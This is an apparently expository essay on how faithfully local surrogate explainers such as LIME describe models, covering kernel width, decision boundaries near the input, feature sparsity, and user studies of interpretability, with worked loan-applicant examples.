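Even when the regression works perfectly, someone still has to choose the width. Consider f(x) = x + 0.05 · sin(40x), a steady upward trend with small ripples. At x = π/40 ≈ 0.079, a ripple is falling, and the slope of f is −1.

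| Spread s | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The narrow and wide surrogates both fit their own neighbourhoods well, but their slopes have opposite signs. Someone who could raise x by only 0.01 should use the negative slope, and someone planning to raise it by 0.3 should use the positive one. Plumb and colleagues also argue against relying on the gradient alone, using a wavy function whose tangents at two nearby points are very different.

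R² can't settle the choice of kernel width in this example, although it is a common guide. Gaudel and colleagues recommend it because, in their time-series tests, R² peaked at the same widths where the explanations best matched the parts of the series that the model used. OptiLIME searches for the largest width that reaches a target R² set by the user, such as 0.9, on the grounds that wider kernels give more stable explanations. Visani and colleagues support this with a one-dimensional curve for which R² fell steadily as the kernel widened. For the rippled function, however, R² falls and then rises again, so a target of 0.85 matches two widths, about 0.016 and 0.084, which give slopes of about −0.6 and 1.0.

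The claim that a wider neighbourhood gives more stable explanations also depends on how the program samples. When Agarwal and colleagues varied the spread of the samples on a bankruptcy dataset, C-LIME converged faster when the spread was smaller. The curvature formula would suggest this, since the error left by the line shrinks with s², faster than the spread itself. In OptiLIME, by contrast, the samples still cover the whole training distribution when the kernel narrows, so fewer of them have any influence.

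The best width can vary greatly between inputs to the same model. Gaudel and colleagues found that s-LIME's R² peaked at σ = 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three time series classified by one ResNet. *Regional Explanations* reports that a slight change in width could considerably alter LIME's coefficients on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. In a real application, nobody knows a feature's true local importance, so the width can't be tuned to match it.

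A practical alternative is for the tester to choose the neighbourhood's size based on the decision the explanation should inform. If the loan applicant could realistically raise her income by £5,000, the neighbourhood should extend about that far, and the tester should then check whether a line fits there. If it doesn't, narrowing the kernel until R² improves would only describe accurately the effect of changes too small to help her.

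### No explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalise this dependence on the neighbourhood. They show that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to f near x and differ only in how they alter x and measure error. SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient add continuous noise. LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression) and occlusion switch features on and off. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scale the whole input towards zero.

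These choices affect the surrogate's weights even when f is linear. Suppose f contains the term 0.02 times income in thousands of pounds. Adding noise to income gives a weight of 0.02, which is the slope. Switching income between £25,000 and zero gives a weight of 0.5, which is also correct but is the slope times the value, 25.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the family G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least d(f, G). In the proof, this second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to the input where the explanation's error is largest.

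The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the second neighbourhood may extend far beyond anything a user would call local, and the theorem concerns the worst error on it, which could occur at a single point. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees no error. For the rippled function, it guarantees an error of only 0.05, the height of a ripple, although the narrow surrogate has a much larger error a short distance away.

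Their experiments are more informative about ordinary use. For a neural network that predicts life expectancy, they altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important. If the explanation is good, this should leave the prediction nearly unchanged. The on/off and scaling methods did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. As with the removal tests described earlier, each method had an advantage when the test altered inputs in the same way as the method.

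*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, claiming that a local explanation carries no tangible information about f unless one can assume that f is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. The curvature formula shows why this is true when the explanation is a slope. Without a limit on H, knowing b at one point does not limit f at any given distance from that point. If the bank supplied such a limit along with the weights, the applicant could work out how far to trust them.

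### Training the model to fit its explanations

A bank that builds its own model has another option, which is to make f less curved. Plumb and colleagues do this with ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), which adds a penalty during training:

minimise the average over training inputs of [ prediction loss + γ · R(f, x) ]

To compute R, the program draws samples around x, fits a linear model to f's outputs on them and takes the model's mean squared error. This error estimates neighbourhood fidelity, and γ is the weight on it. For a quadratic f with enough samples, R is about s⁴|H|²/2, so it penalizes curvature and interactions but not slopes.

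The table compares ordinary networks with ExpO networks on test data. Plumb and colleagues scaled the outcomes to a variance of 1. Lower values are better in every column.

| Dataset | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO | LIME fidelity, ordinary | LIME fidelity, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
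| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release years | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

The squared gap between LIME and the model fell by 28% to 92%, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the hospital data, the gap fell by more than 70%, and accuracy was 83.4% with the penalty and 83.0% without it. Standard penalties on the size of a network's parameters had very little effect on fidelity, so simplifying the network is not enough on its own to produce the gain.

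The improvement for LIME probably has less to do with curvature close to x than the formula suggests. On house prices, the gap at x fell just as much, so ExpO seems to have helped mainly by making the networks closer to linear across the wide region where LIME fits its linear model. The penalty used a spread of 0.5, five times the spread used in the evaluation.

Each penalty calculation needs at least as many samples as features, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It improved fidelity less on average than the full penalty, perhaps because it can't detect interactions between features, which can be large even when the model is linear along each feature.

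These results suggest that the ordinary networks had unnecessary curvature. Flattening a model of a sharply curved relationship would lose some accuracy. Plumb and colleagues show this trade-off on breast-cancer data by deliberately setting the penalty too high, which reduced LIME's squared gap from 0.1 to 0.0035 but made the model less accurate. Also, only whoever trains the model can use ExpO, so an applicant or outside auditor has to work with whatever curvature the bank has left in it.

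## Decision boundaries near the input

The curvature formula assumes that f changes smoothly, but the outputs of many classifiers jump. Some classifiers return only a decision, and the probability from a tree-based model stays constant across a region and then changes abruptly. The slope of f is zero on both sides of a jump, so the slope at x doesn't show how close the jump is. A jump affects the surrogate only if some of the samples land beyond it.

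### A single step

Suppose a lender looks only at income, with f = 0 (refusal) below a threshold and f = 1 (a loan) above it. An applicant's income is a distance d below the threshold, and the tester draws samples around her from a normal distribution with spread s. The fitted slope is still the average slope of f over the neighbourhood, provided that the jump counts as a very steep slope over a very narrow interval. Its contribution is its height, 1, times the density of samples at the threshold:

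slope = φ(d/s) / s

R² = φ(d/s)² / [Φ(d/s) · (1 − Φ(d/s))]

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(t) is the share of standard normal values below t. The table gives results for d = 1. Its last column is the distance from x at which g reaches 0.5, where someone using g would expect the decision to change.

| Spread s | Samples beyond the threshold | Fitted slope | R² | RMSE | Where g reaches 0.5 |
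|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 934 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 1.02 |

The slope is largest when s = d and approaches zero as s shrinks. For a smooth f with a nonzero slope at x, narrowing the neighbourhood eventually improves the explanation, but here it removes the threshold from the explanation altogether. At s = 0.25, there is about an 85% chance that none of 5,000 samples fall beyond the threshold, in which case the slope is exactly zero. The RMSE of 0.006 looks excellent because f has the same value across nearly all of that neighbourhood.

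R² cannot exceed 2/π, or about 0.64, because a straight line can't fit a step exactly. It reaches that value when the applicant is exactly at the threshold. In that case g crosses 0.5 in the right place and matches all the lender's decisions, yet its R² would fall short of a target such as the 0.9 used as an example for OptiLIME.

With several features and a flat boundary, each weight is φ(d/s)/s times the corresponding component of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The weights are therefore in the right proportions at any neighbourhood width if samples are unlimited, but when they are limited, a narrow neighbourhood usually makes the proportions wrong too.

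### Random forests as staircases

A random forest averages many trees, so its predicted probability changes in many small jumps. The fitted slope is the sum of these jumps, each multiplied by the density of samples at its threshold. Suppose the probability rises by 0.01 at thresholds spaced 0.1 apart. At s = 0.5, the samples span many thresholds, and the fitted slope is about 0.10 everywhere. At s = 0.01, the slope is almost zero for an applicant midway between two thresholds and 0.24 for one who is 0.01 from a threshold.

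LIME's default bins add a different problem. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of its explanations of each function. They use this to analyse a decision tree one leaf at a time, and find artefacts that can make the explanations misleading.

Suppose the income threshold is £25,000, inside the bin from £19,000 to £27,000, and a quarter of the copies drawn from that bin exceed it. The lender refuses every copy in the lowest bin and accepts every copy in the two highest. Because this model has no interactions, the earlier formula for the income coefficient (f's average in the applicant's bin minus its average in the others) holds at any kernel width and gives 1/4 − 2/3 = −0.42. Applicants on £24,000 and £26,000 both get this coefficient, although the lender refuses the first and accepts the second.

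If two-thirds of the copies in the bin exceeded the threshold, the coefficient would be exactly zero, even though the lender considers only income. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar cancellation for a linear model with ten features. Changing the number of bins from four to five brought all the coefficients close to zero for an input in the middle of the data.

### The half-moons experiment

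Laugel and colleagues tested whether LIME follows a random forest's decision boundary near the input. They used 1,000 points from half-moons, a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Their forest, trained with default settings, had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out points. They then ran LIME on individual points and drew the line where the surrogate g equals 0.5. Because the data has only two features, they could compare this line directly with the forest's boundary.

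LIME's lines had similar slopes for three points in different parts of the data, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. Near one point, the closest part of the boundary sloped downwards while LIME's line sloped upwards. LIME drew its samples from the whole dataset, and its lines roughly followed the overall division between the crescents.

The scores agreed with the pictures. In this experiment, LIME's LocalFid was lower in small balls than in large ones. A map of the test points at a radius of 0.3 showed that LIME did worst where the nearby boundary differed from the overall trend. Laugel and colleagues conclude that features with a global influence can hide features that matter only locally. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a Python toolbox for auditing models, reports a similar problem on the same kind of data. An almost vertical line would have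 fitted the nearby boundary well, but a LIME-style surrogate produced a tilted one. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a plot without a fidelity score.

### Sampling around the nearest boundary point

Laugel and colleagues propose moving the samples to the boundary. Their method, Local Surrogate, has three steps:

1. Generate points in larger and larger spheres around x until f gives one of them a different decision. This search comes from an algorithm called GrowingSpheres.
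2. Draw samples uniformly from a ball around that point, so that they include both decisions.
3. Run f on the samples and fit a linear surrogate to the results.

In the step example, this is equivalent to setting d to zero. The samples then fall on both sides of the threshold, no matter how narrow their spread.

They compared Local Surrogate with default LIME and with LIME-K, which is LIME with a kernel width tuned for each dataset. The table gives the mean LocalFid, measured by AUC, with the standard deviation in brackets.

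| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.03) |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.02) |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.12) |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.79 (0.07) |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.13) | 0.98 (0.02) |

The paper's text gives a test radius of 0.2 for half-moons and 0.05 for the other datasets, but the table's caption gives 0.05 for all of them. The half-moons row may therefore not be comparable with the rest.

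On half-moons, narrowing LIME's kernel gave nearly all of the improvement. On the other four datasets it helped little or not at all, and Local Surrogate beat LIME-K by 0.09 to 0.15. These gains are large, and the test scored every method in a ball around x, a different region from the one where Local Surrogate draws its samples. But moving the samples may not account for the whole gain, because Local Surrogate also seems to fit the forest's decisions, whereas LIME fits its probabilities. AUC is undefined when a ball contains only one decision, so the averages presumably describe inputs close to a boundary, where Local Surrogate should help most.

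The search becomes harder as the number of features grows, because a step in a random direction makes little progress towards any particular boundary. With 100 features and 10,000 random points per sphere, the search would typically first cross a flat boundary on a sphere whose radius is nearly three times the shortest distance from the input to the boundary. This hardly matters for a flat boundary, because the perpendicular direction is the same everywhere. If the boundary bends, however, the surrogate may describe a part of it far from the part nearest the input.

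*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that needs fewer queries. The program takes the training points closest to x that f classifies differently and looks for the boundary along the straight line from x to each of them. On each line, it repeatedly halves the interval in which the decision changes, and it then keeps the closest crossing it found. Ten lines with ten halvings each need about 100 queries, whatever the number of features. Because each line ends at a real case, the crossing is less likely to describe an impossible application. But the program can miss a closer boundary that lies between its lines, and it needs training data, which an applicant wouldn't have.

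They report that this method consistently beat LIME and MAPLE on standard tabular datasets. The test measured how well each surrogate approximated the nearest part of the boundary, which their method is designed to do and the other two are not.

### Several boundaries close together

A wide neighbourhood often covers more than one boundary, and the linear surrogate then fits a single slope across all of them. Suppose a fraud check accepts only payments within a certain range, and a payment is exactly in the middle of it. The jumps at the lower and upper limits have opposite signs, so they cancel, and the fitted weight on the amount is zero however wide the neighbourhood is. An auditor who concluded that the amount doesn't matter would be wrong, because the check would reject the payment if the amount rose or fell far enough.

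The surrogate combines boundaries in different features instead of cancelling them. Suppose the lender would accept a refused applicant if her income rose by 1 unit or her debts fell by 1.5 units, on a common scale. The smallest change that would get her accepted is in income alone. At s = 1, the surrogate's weights are 0.23 for income and 0.11 for lower debts. At s = 4, they are 0.062 and 0.056, so the two features look almost equally useful. If she changed both in proportion to the weights at s = 4, she would have cut her debts by 0.89 units unnecessarily by the time her income had risen enough. At s = 0.25, the income weight is about 22,000 times the debt weight, so the direction is almost exactly right, but both weights are too small to detect with an ordinary number of samples.

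Vlassopoulos and colleagues built a test for this situation from 6,000 artificial pictures of flowers. A flower belongs to class A only if it satisfies two linear conditions. Both conditions use petal length and petal width, but only one uses colour and only the other uses sepal length. An explanation for a flower near the boundary set by the colour condition should therefore ignore sepal length, whereas an explanation that blended the two boundaries would include it. They trained an image network to classify the flowers almost perfectly and report that their method recovered the coefficients of the conditions with high accuracy.

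Finding one boundary point avoids the blend but leaves out every other boundary. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of Local Surrogate, which several of them had helped to develop, in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. They say that capturing a boundary fully may take several points in different directions, and that it is unclear how large the ball around the boundary point should be. LORE, a rule-based method, uses a genetic algorithm to explore the surrounding boundary more widely, but they find no clear definition of "local" in it either.

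An explanation with two boundary points would give the applicant above two options. This would be more useful than the nearest point alone if she can't raise her income.

### Three concentric spheres

In the examples so far, a flat boundary fits well once the samples are in the right place. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case where a flat boundary fits only inside a ball that contains almost no data. From here on, d is the number of dimensions.

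The data lie on three spheres with the same centre, and each sphere holds a third of the data. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the others are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The classifier f returns −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the inner and outer ones. An explanation consists of a ball containing a chosen point on the outer sphere, together with a linear classifier for the data in that ball. Their Theorem 5.1 states that every such explanation has at least one of these faults:

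- a local loss of at least 1/6, so that it misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in the ball
- a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), so that the ball contains at most that share of all the data.

In 20 dimensions, 3^(1−d) is 3^(−19), which is less than one in a billion. Neither a larger ball nor a better choice of weights solves this problem.

The proof pairs each point on the middle sphere with the point directly above it on a neighbouring sphere. The two points in a pair need different labels, so a linear classifier gets both right only if its flat boundary passes between them. Because the points are extremely close together and the spheres curve away from any flat boundary, the boundary can separate at most a third of the pairs in a large ball. Each remaining pair contains at least one error, so the error rate among the paired points is at least 1/3. These points make up at least half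 the data in the ball, so the error rate over the whole ball is at least 1/6.

The printed proof mistakenly assumes that a cap extending 60 degrees from its centre covers at most 3^(1−d) of a sphere. In 20 dimensions, such a cap covers about 1%, so the proof doesn't apply to balls with a local mass between those values. The gap can probably be closed, because the spheres are so close together that a flat boundary also fails on much smaller caps.

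The closeness of the spheres is also the main reason to be cautious about applying this result to real data. The outer gap is 1/(3,584d²) and the inner gap is 1/(3,670,016d⁴). In 20 dimensions, the outer gap is about one part in 1.4 million of the radius and the inner gap is less than two parts in a trillion. Few real measurements are that precise, and if a bank's decisions changed twice over such a distance, that instability would be a more serious problem than its explanations.

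The theorem proves that no linear explainer can guarantee both a low loss and a reasonable local mass for every dataset and classifier, even when f follows a simple rule. It doesn't estimate how often real models behave like this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers have a similarly tiny local mass, since the weights for one picture's pixels would hardly apply to another picture. This is plausible, but they infer it from published examples and don't measure it. The difficulty is specific to explanations with flat boundaries, because a rule with two thresholds on the distance from the centre would reproduce f perfectly.

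### The slope at x or the nearest change

Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that explanations of classifiers should depend only on the decision boundary. They say a mortgage applicant who was refused may not care what would have lowered her estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would probably want to know what would have changed the decision. They add that developers usually train classifiers to get decisions right, so the probabilities are often poorly calibrated (for example, events given a probability of 0.62 don't happen 62% of the time).

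The mortgage argument is strong when the bank only accepts or refuses applications, but weaker when the bank uses the probability to set an interest rate, because a change from 0.62 to 0.61 could then affect what the applicant pays. Poor calibration is a reason to distrust the probability as a forecast, but the bank may still act on it, and the applicant would then need an explanation of the number the bank used.

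A boundary explanation can also describe a region far from the applicant. If she scores 0.10 and the threshold is 0.80, the nearest acceptable application may differ from hers in almost every respect, and the weights there may explain little about her own score. As with prescriptivity, "nearest" depends on the units, and reaching the nearest acceptable application may require a change she can't make, such as being ten years older.

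Poyiadzi and colleagues say the choice depends on the reader, and complain that developers of surrogate methods rarely say which reader's needs a method serves. A refused customer may want to know how she differs from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. For the refused customer, the nearest feasible changes seem the better default, especially if f is a random forest whose slope at x is zero. A regulator who wants to know whether a postcode lowers scores across a neighbourhood needs an average effect over that neighbourhood, including people nowhere near the threshold.

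*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* proposes another target, the relevance error. For a classifier f, this is the probability that f classifies an input differently from x, given that the linear explanation scores both the same. The relevance error does not locate the decision boundary.

The fidelity error limits how large the relevance error can be. The method forces g(x) to equal f(x), so if g gives another input the same score as x but f gives it a different decision, g is wrong about that input. The inputs that g scores the same as x include all those that share x's values on the k features in the explanation, and these have a probability of (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) in the method's neighbourhood. The relevance error is therefore at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, which is a quarter of the mean squared gap between f and g when decisions are coded as −1 and +1. With five features,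 the factor is 1.9 at σ = 2 but 32 at σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, so good fidelity in a wide neighbourhood guarantees very little about relevance.

The slope at x reveals little about f at a distance unless f's curvature is limited. Counterfactuals, which are inputs that get a different decision, have a similar weakness. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, calls an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that counterfactuals aren't informative if f could be any differentiable function, but become informative if f is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that its output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

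For example, if the bank guaranteed that its probability never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000 of income, an applicant at 0.71 would know that she needs at least another £4,500 to reach 0.80 through income alone. A search for boundary points can't establish such a minimum, because it may have missed a closer one.

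## Sparsity and the cost of a short explanation

LIME usually reports only a few features, so g can miss part of f even when f is linear. A tester can measure this error separately from the errors caused by interactions, curvature and jumps.

### Separating the two errors

Let g_all be the least-squares surrogate that uses every feature, and g_K the one that uses only K of them. Whatever g_all misses is uncorrelated with every feature, because least squares would otherwise have used the correlation to improve the fit. The squared errors therefore add up:

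E[(f − g_K)²] = E[(f − g_all)²] + E[(g_all − g_K)²]

The first term on the right comes from the linear form and the second from the feature limit. As shares of f's variance, they equal 1 − R²_all and R²_all − R²_K.

Suppose the loan applicant's explanation has three features and an R² of 0.60. The tester refits the surrogate with all ten features, using copies that f has already scored, and R² rises to 0.75. The three-feature limit then leaves 0.15 of f's variance unexplained, and the linear form leaves the other 0.25. Adding features could recover only the 0.15. A richer surrogate might recover some of the 0.25, but it would give the applicant more numbers to read (a full quadratic in ten features has 66 coefficients).

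The split is only approximate with LIME's ridge regression. With hundreds of super-pixels, the tester should also calculate both scores on fresh copies.

### A model that is exactly linear

Take a model with ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1:

f = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + … + x₁₀

Its variance is 16 + 9 + 4 + 7 = 36. Because the features are independent, the best sparse surrogate keeps the original weights of the features it includes, and its R² is the sum of the squares of those weights divided by 36.

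| Features kept | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |

All of this error comes from the limit on the number of features. The seven features left out of a three-feature explanation together account for 19% of the variance, more than the 11% that x₃ contributes, even though the explanation's R² of 0.81 looks respectable. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on all seven gains 7 points from them, compared with 4 points for the same advantage on x₁, but her explanation wouldn't mention any of the seven.

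With six features, the program has to pick three of the seven equal ones. There are 35 ways to do this, and nothing in f favours any of them, so the features the applicant reads about can depend on random variation in the sampling.

### How the program chooses the features

Checking every possible set is easy for a small table but not for an image. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten, and about 82 billion ways to choose six super-pixels from 200. The Python package lime offers three shortcuts:

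- Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves R² most.
- Highest weights fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights, after multiplying each weight by the feature's value at x.
- Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Features enter as the penalty falls, and the program uses a point with no more than K of them.

By default, the package uses forward selection for up to six features and highest weights for more than six. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value makes no difference for on/off features, which all equal 1 at x. But with binning switched off, the package standardises numerical features, so an exactly average income becomes 0. An applicant with that income would never see it in a highest-weights explanation, however much the model relied on it.

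If the features are independent and vary equally, all three methods rank them by the size of their weights, apart from that multiplication. Correlated features can separate the methods. Suppose that

f = 0.65 · income + 0.55 · savings + 1.00 · payment record

where each feature has a standard deviation of 1, income and savings have a correlation of 0.9, and payment record is independent of both. The table ranks highest weights by the weights alone and refits the chosen features by least squares.

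| Method | One feature | R² | Two features | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | Income | 0.55 | Income, payment record | 0.98 |
| Highest weights | Payment record | 0.42 | Payment record, income | 0.98 |
| Lasso | Income | 0.55 | Income, savings | 0.58 |

The highest-weights method chooses the wrong first feature because the regression divides the shared effect of income and savings between their two weights. The lasso chooses the wrong second feature because its penalty keeps the income weight small at first. This leaves much of the variation related to income unexplained, and savings correlates with that remainder more strongly than payment record does.

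Forward selection has a different weakness, which is that it never removes a feature it has chosen. Suppose f is the sum of two independent features, and a third feature that f doesn't use has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The third feature alone gives an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for either of the others, so forward selection picks it first. The resulting two-feature surrogate has an R² of 0.78, while the two features that f uses would give an R² of 1.

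Correlations this strong are more likely when a surrogate is fitted to real cases, as in MAPLE, than when it is fitted to copies with independently altered columns, as in LIME for tabular data. They can also arise by chance when a narrow kernel leaves only a few copies with any weight.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* replaces these shortcuts with an exact search by mixed integer programming, which can prove that no other set of K features does better on the sampled copies. The search takes seconds on small and medium datasets but can't complete the proof on the largest ones. A faster approximate method gives nearly the same relevance error, and both methods have lower relevance error than LIME at the feature limits tested. LIME sometimes has lower fidelity error because, unlike theirs, its surrogate doesn't have to equal f at x. With a strict feature limit, it is harder to meet that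 requirement without losing accuracy elsewhere.

### A feature hidden behind another

A sparse surrogate can have an excellent R² and still leave out a feature that matters. Let

f = x₁ + 0.8x₂

where both features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The variance of f is 1 + 0.64 + 2(0.8)(0.9) = 3.08. The covariance of f with x₁ is 1 + 0.8(0.9) = 1.72, so the best one-feature surrogate is 1.72x₁, with an R² of 1.72²/3.08 = 0.96.

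If the tester instead perturbs the features independently, the variance of f is 1.64. The best one-feature surrogate then uses x₁ with its true weight of 1 and has an R² of 1/1.64 = 0.61. The surrogate fitted to the correlated data has an R² of only 0.29 on these perturbations, because its weight of 1.72 includes part of x₂'s effect.

Suppose x₁ is the length of an applicant's credit history and x₂ is her age, which the law may protect. The short explanation fitted to real applicants lists only credit history, but two applicants with identical histories get scores 0.8 apart if their ages differ by one standard deviation. This barely lowers R² because few people with the same history differ that much in age. A lender that ignored age and used 1.72x₁ would get the same explanation, with an R² of 1 instead of 0.96. The 0.04 difference in R² would be an auditor's only hint that one lender uses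 age and the other doesn't.

The same thing can happen if x₂ is a proxy, such as a postcode that is closely related to ethnicity. The auditor can't ask what the postcode stands for if it isn't on the list.

Independent perturbations make the omission easier to notice, since an R² of 0.61 suggests that something is missing. But they don't identify the missing feature, and they include implausible applicants. Keeping sensitive features in the surrogate, whatever their rank, is a better precaution. With both features included, least squares recovers the weights 1 and 0.8 from either set of samples. However, the auditor has to know in advance which features could be sensitive.

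### How fidelity changes with length

Recent studies of real models also find that the first few features matter most, although much of the evidence concerns global surrogates. *φ-Table* (2025) fits a table of coefficients to a random forest's predictions, using the three, five or seven features that SHAP ranks highest. Fidelity usually improved with more features, and the largest gain often came between three and five. On two datasets, however, the longer tables fitted better but had more ambiguous or variable coefficients, so adding features can improve the overall fit while making individual weights harder to trust.

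White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, traces a similar curve for classifiers that give each case several labels. The method, FLEX, fits one global linear surrogate for all the labels and keeps the k largest weights for each label. Its fidelity, measured by AUC, rises steadily with k on five datasets. White also compares FLEX with surrogates based on decision trees and the lasso, but scores FLEX on the cases used to fit it and the other surrogates on new cases. This favours FLEX, and the steady rise may partly reflect overfitting.

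Local explanations may be able to be shorter than explanations of the whole model. *ReasonX* (2026) found that shallow decision trees fitted around single inputs already had high fidelity, while for trees fitted to the whole model, higher fidelity came with greater complexity. This supports the idea behind local surrogates, but it doesn't show that a short weighted sum would do as well, because a shallow tree can include interactions between features.

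### A theoretical limit on short explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to prove that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. Rao defines two functions:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k for which some g with K(g) ≤ k has an error of at most δ

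The first gives the best accuracy available at a given length, and the second gives the length needed for a given accuracy.

The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. This follows from the definition of K, because if g matched f everywhere, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The theorem doesn't establish on how many inputs g and f differ, or by how much.

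Rao then derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible distance between an output of f and any other output. For a yes-or-no classifier coded as 0 and 1, the bound is 1, but one wrong decision among billions of inputs is enough to reach it. For a model that returns probabilities, the bound is zero, because two probabilities can be arbitrarily close.

This matters for the paper's most ambitious claim, that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The proof assumes that the unavoidable error grows as f becomes more complex, but the bound doesn't depend on K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f. A counterexample is a linear credit score plus an enormously complicated term that never exceeds a billionth of a point. K(f) can be arbitrarily large, yet a short linear explanation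 is accurate to within a billionth of a point.

Random functions provide better support for the claim. A yes-or-no function of n on/off features is a table of 2ⁿ answers, and Rao argues that if the answers are random, almost any explanation shorter than the table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could store three-quarters of the table and give the more common answer for the rest, which would be wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. The counting argument in the proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. This still shows that some functions have no short and accurate explanation, so a regulator can't demand one for every conceivable model. But a trained model predicts well because its data contain regularities, and a random function has none. Finding out whether a particular bank's model has a short, accurate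 explanation still requires testing it.

The paper also claims that local explanations are much shorter. Suppose f can't change faster than a rate L, and the explanation covers a ball of radius r. The claimed length is then

κ_local(δ) = O(log(Lr/δ))

If r is at most δ/L, the constant f(x) is accurate enough, and the claim holds. But this constant is the same uninformative explanation that has perfect point fidelity. For a larger ball, the proof divides the region into small pieces and gives each its own constant, but it doesn't count the space needed to store the constants. With ten features and Lr/δ = 4, there are on the order of 4¹⁰ pieces, or about a million. For a general f of this kind, the length of the explanation must grow exponentially with the number of features, just as it does for a global explanation.

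Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what people can understand, although Rao treats it as the minimum mental effort an explanation requires. The program for a cryptographic hash function fits on a page or two, but nobody can predict its output by reading it. A table of a thousand postcodes and their prices takes many more bits, yet anyone can look up a price in it. Changing the programming language also changes the measure by up to a constant, which could easily exceed the length of an explanation short enough to read.

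Counting features has the opposite fault. In the ten-feature model above, "add up the other seven" is a short instruction, but a sparsity limit counts it as seven features. An explanation with four entries, x₁, x₂, x₃ and the sum of the rest, would have an R² of 1.

### Whether shorter explanations help people

The usual argument for sparsity comes from psychology. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* cites research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and reason about only four or five interacting variables. Results from experiments with machine-learning models are more mixed.

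Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four online experiments on apartment prices in New York. Participants saw a linear model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed for those apartments.

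In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two features and their weights were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. The test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups who had a model. People who saw eight features and their weights were the worst. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results. Showing the weights therefore helped people predict the model's output only when the list was short.

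Being able to predict the model's output did not make people better at using it. For ordinary apartments, people who saw a model with few features and visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted a price of about $1.5 million, which was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was modest, roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The number of features had no strong effect on this task.

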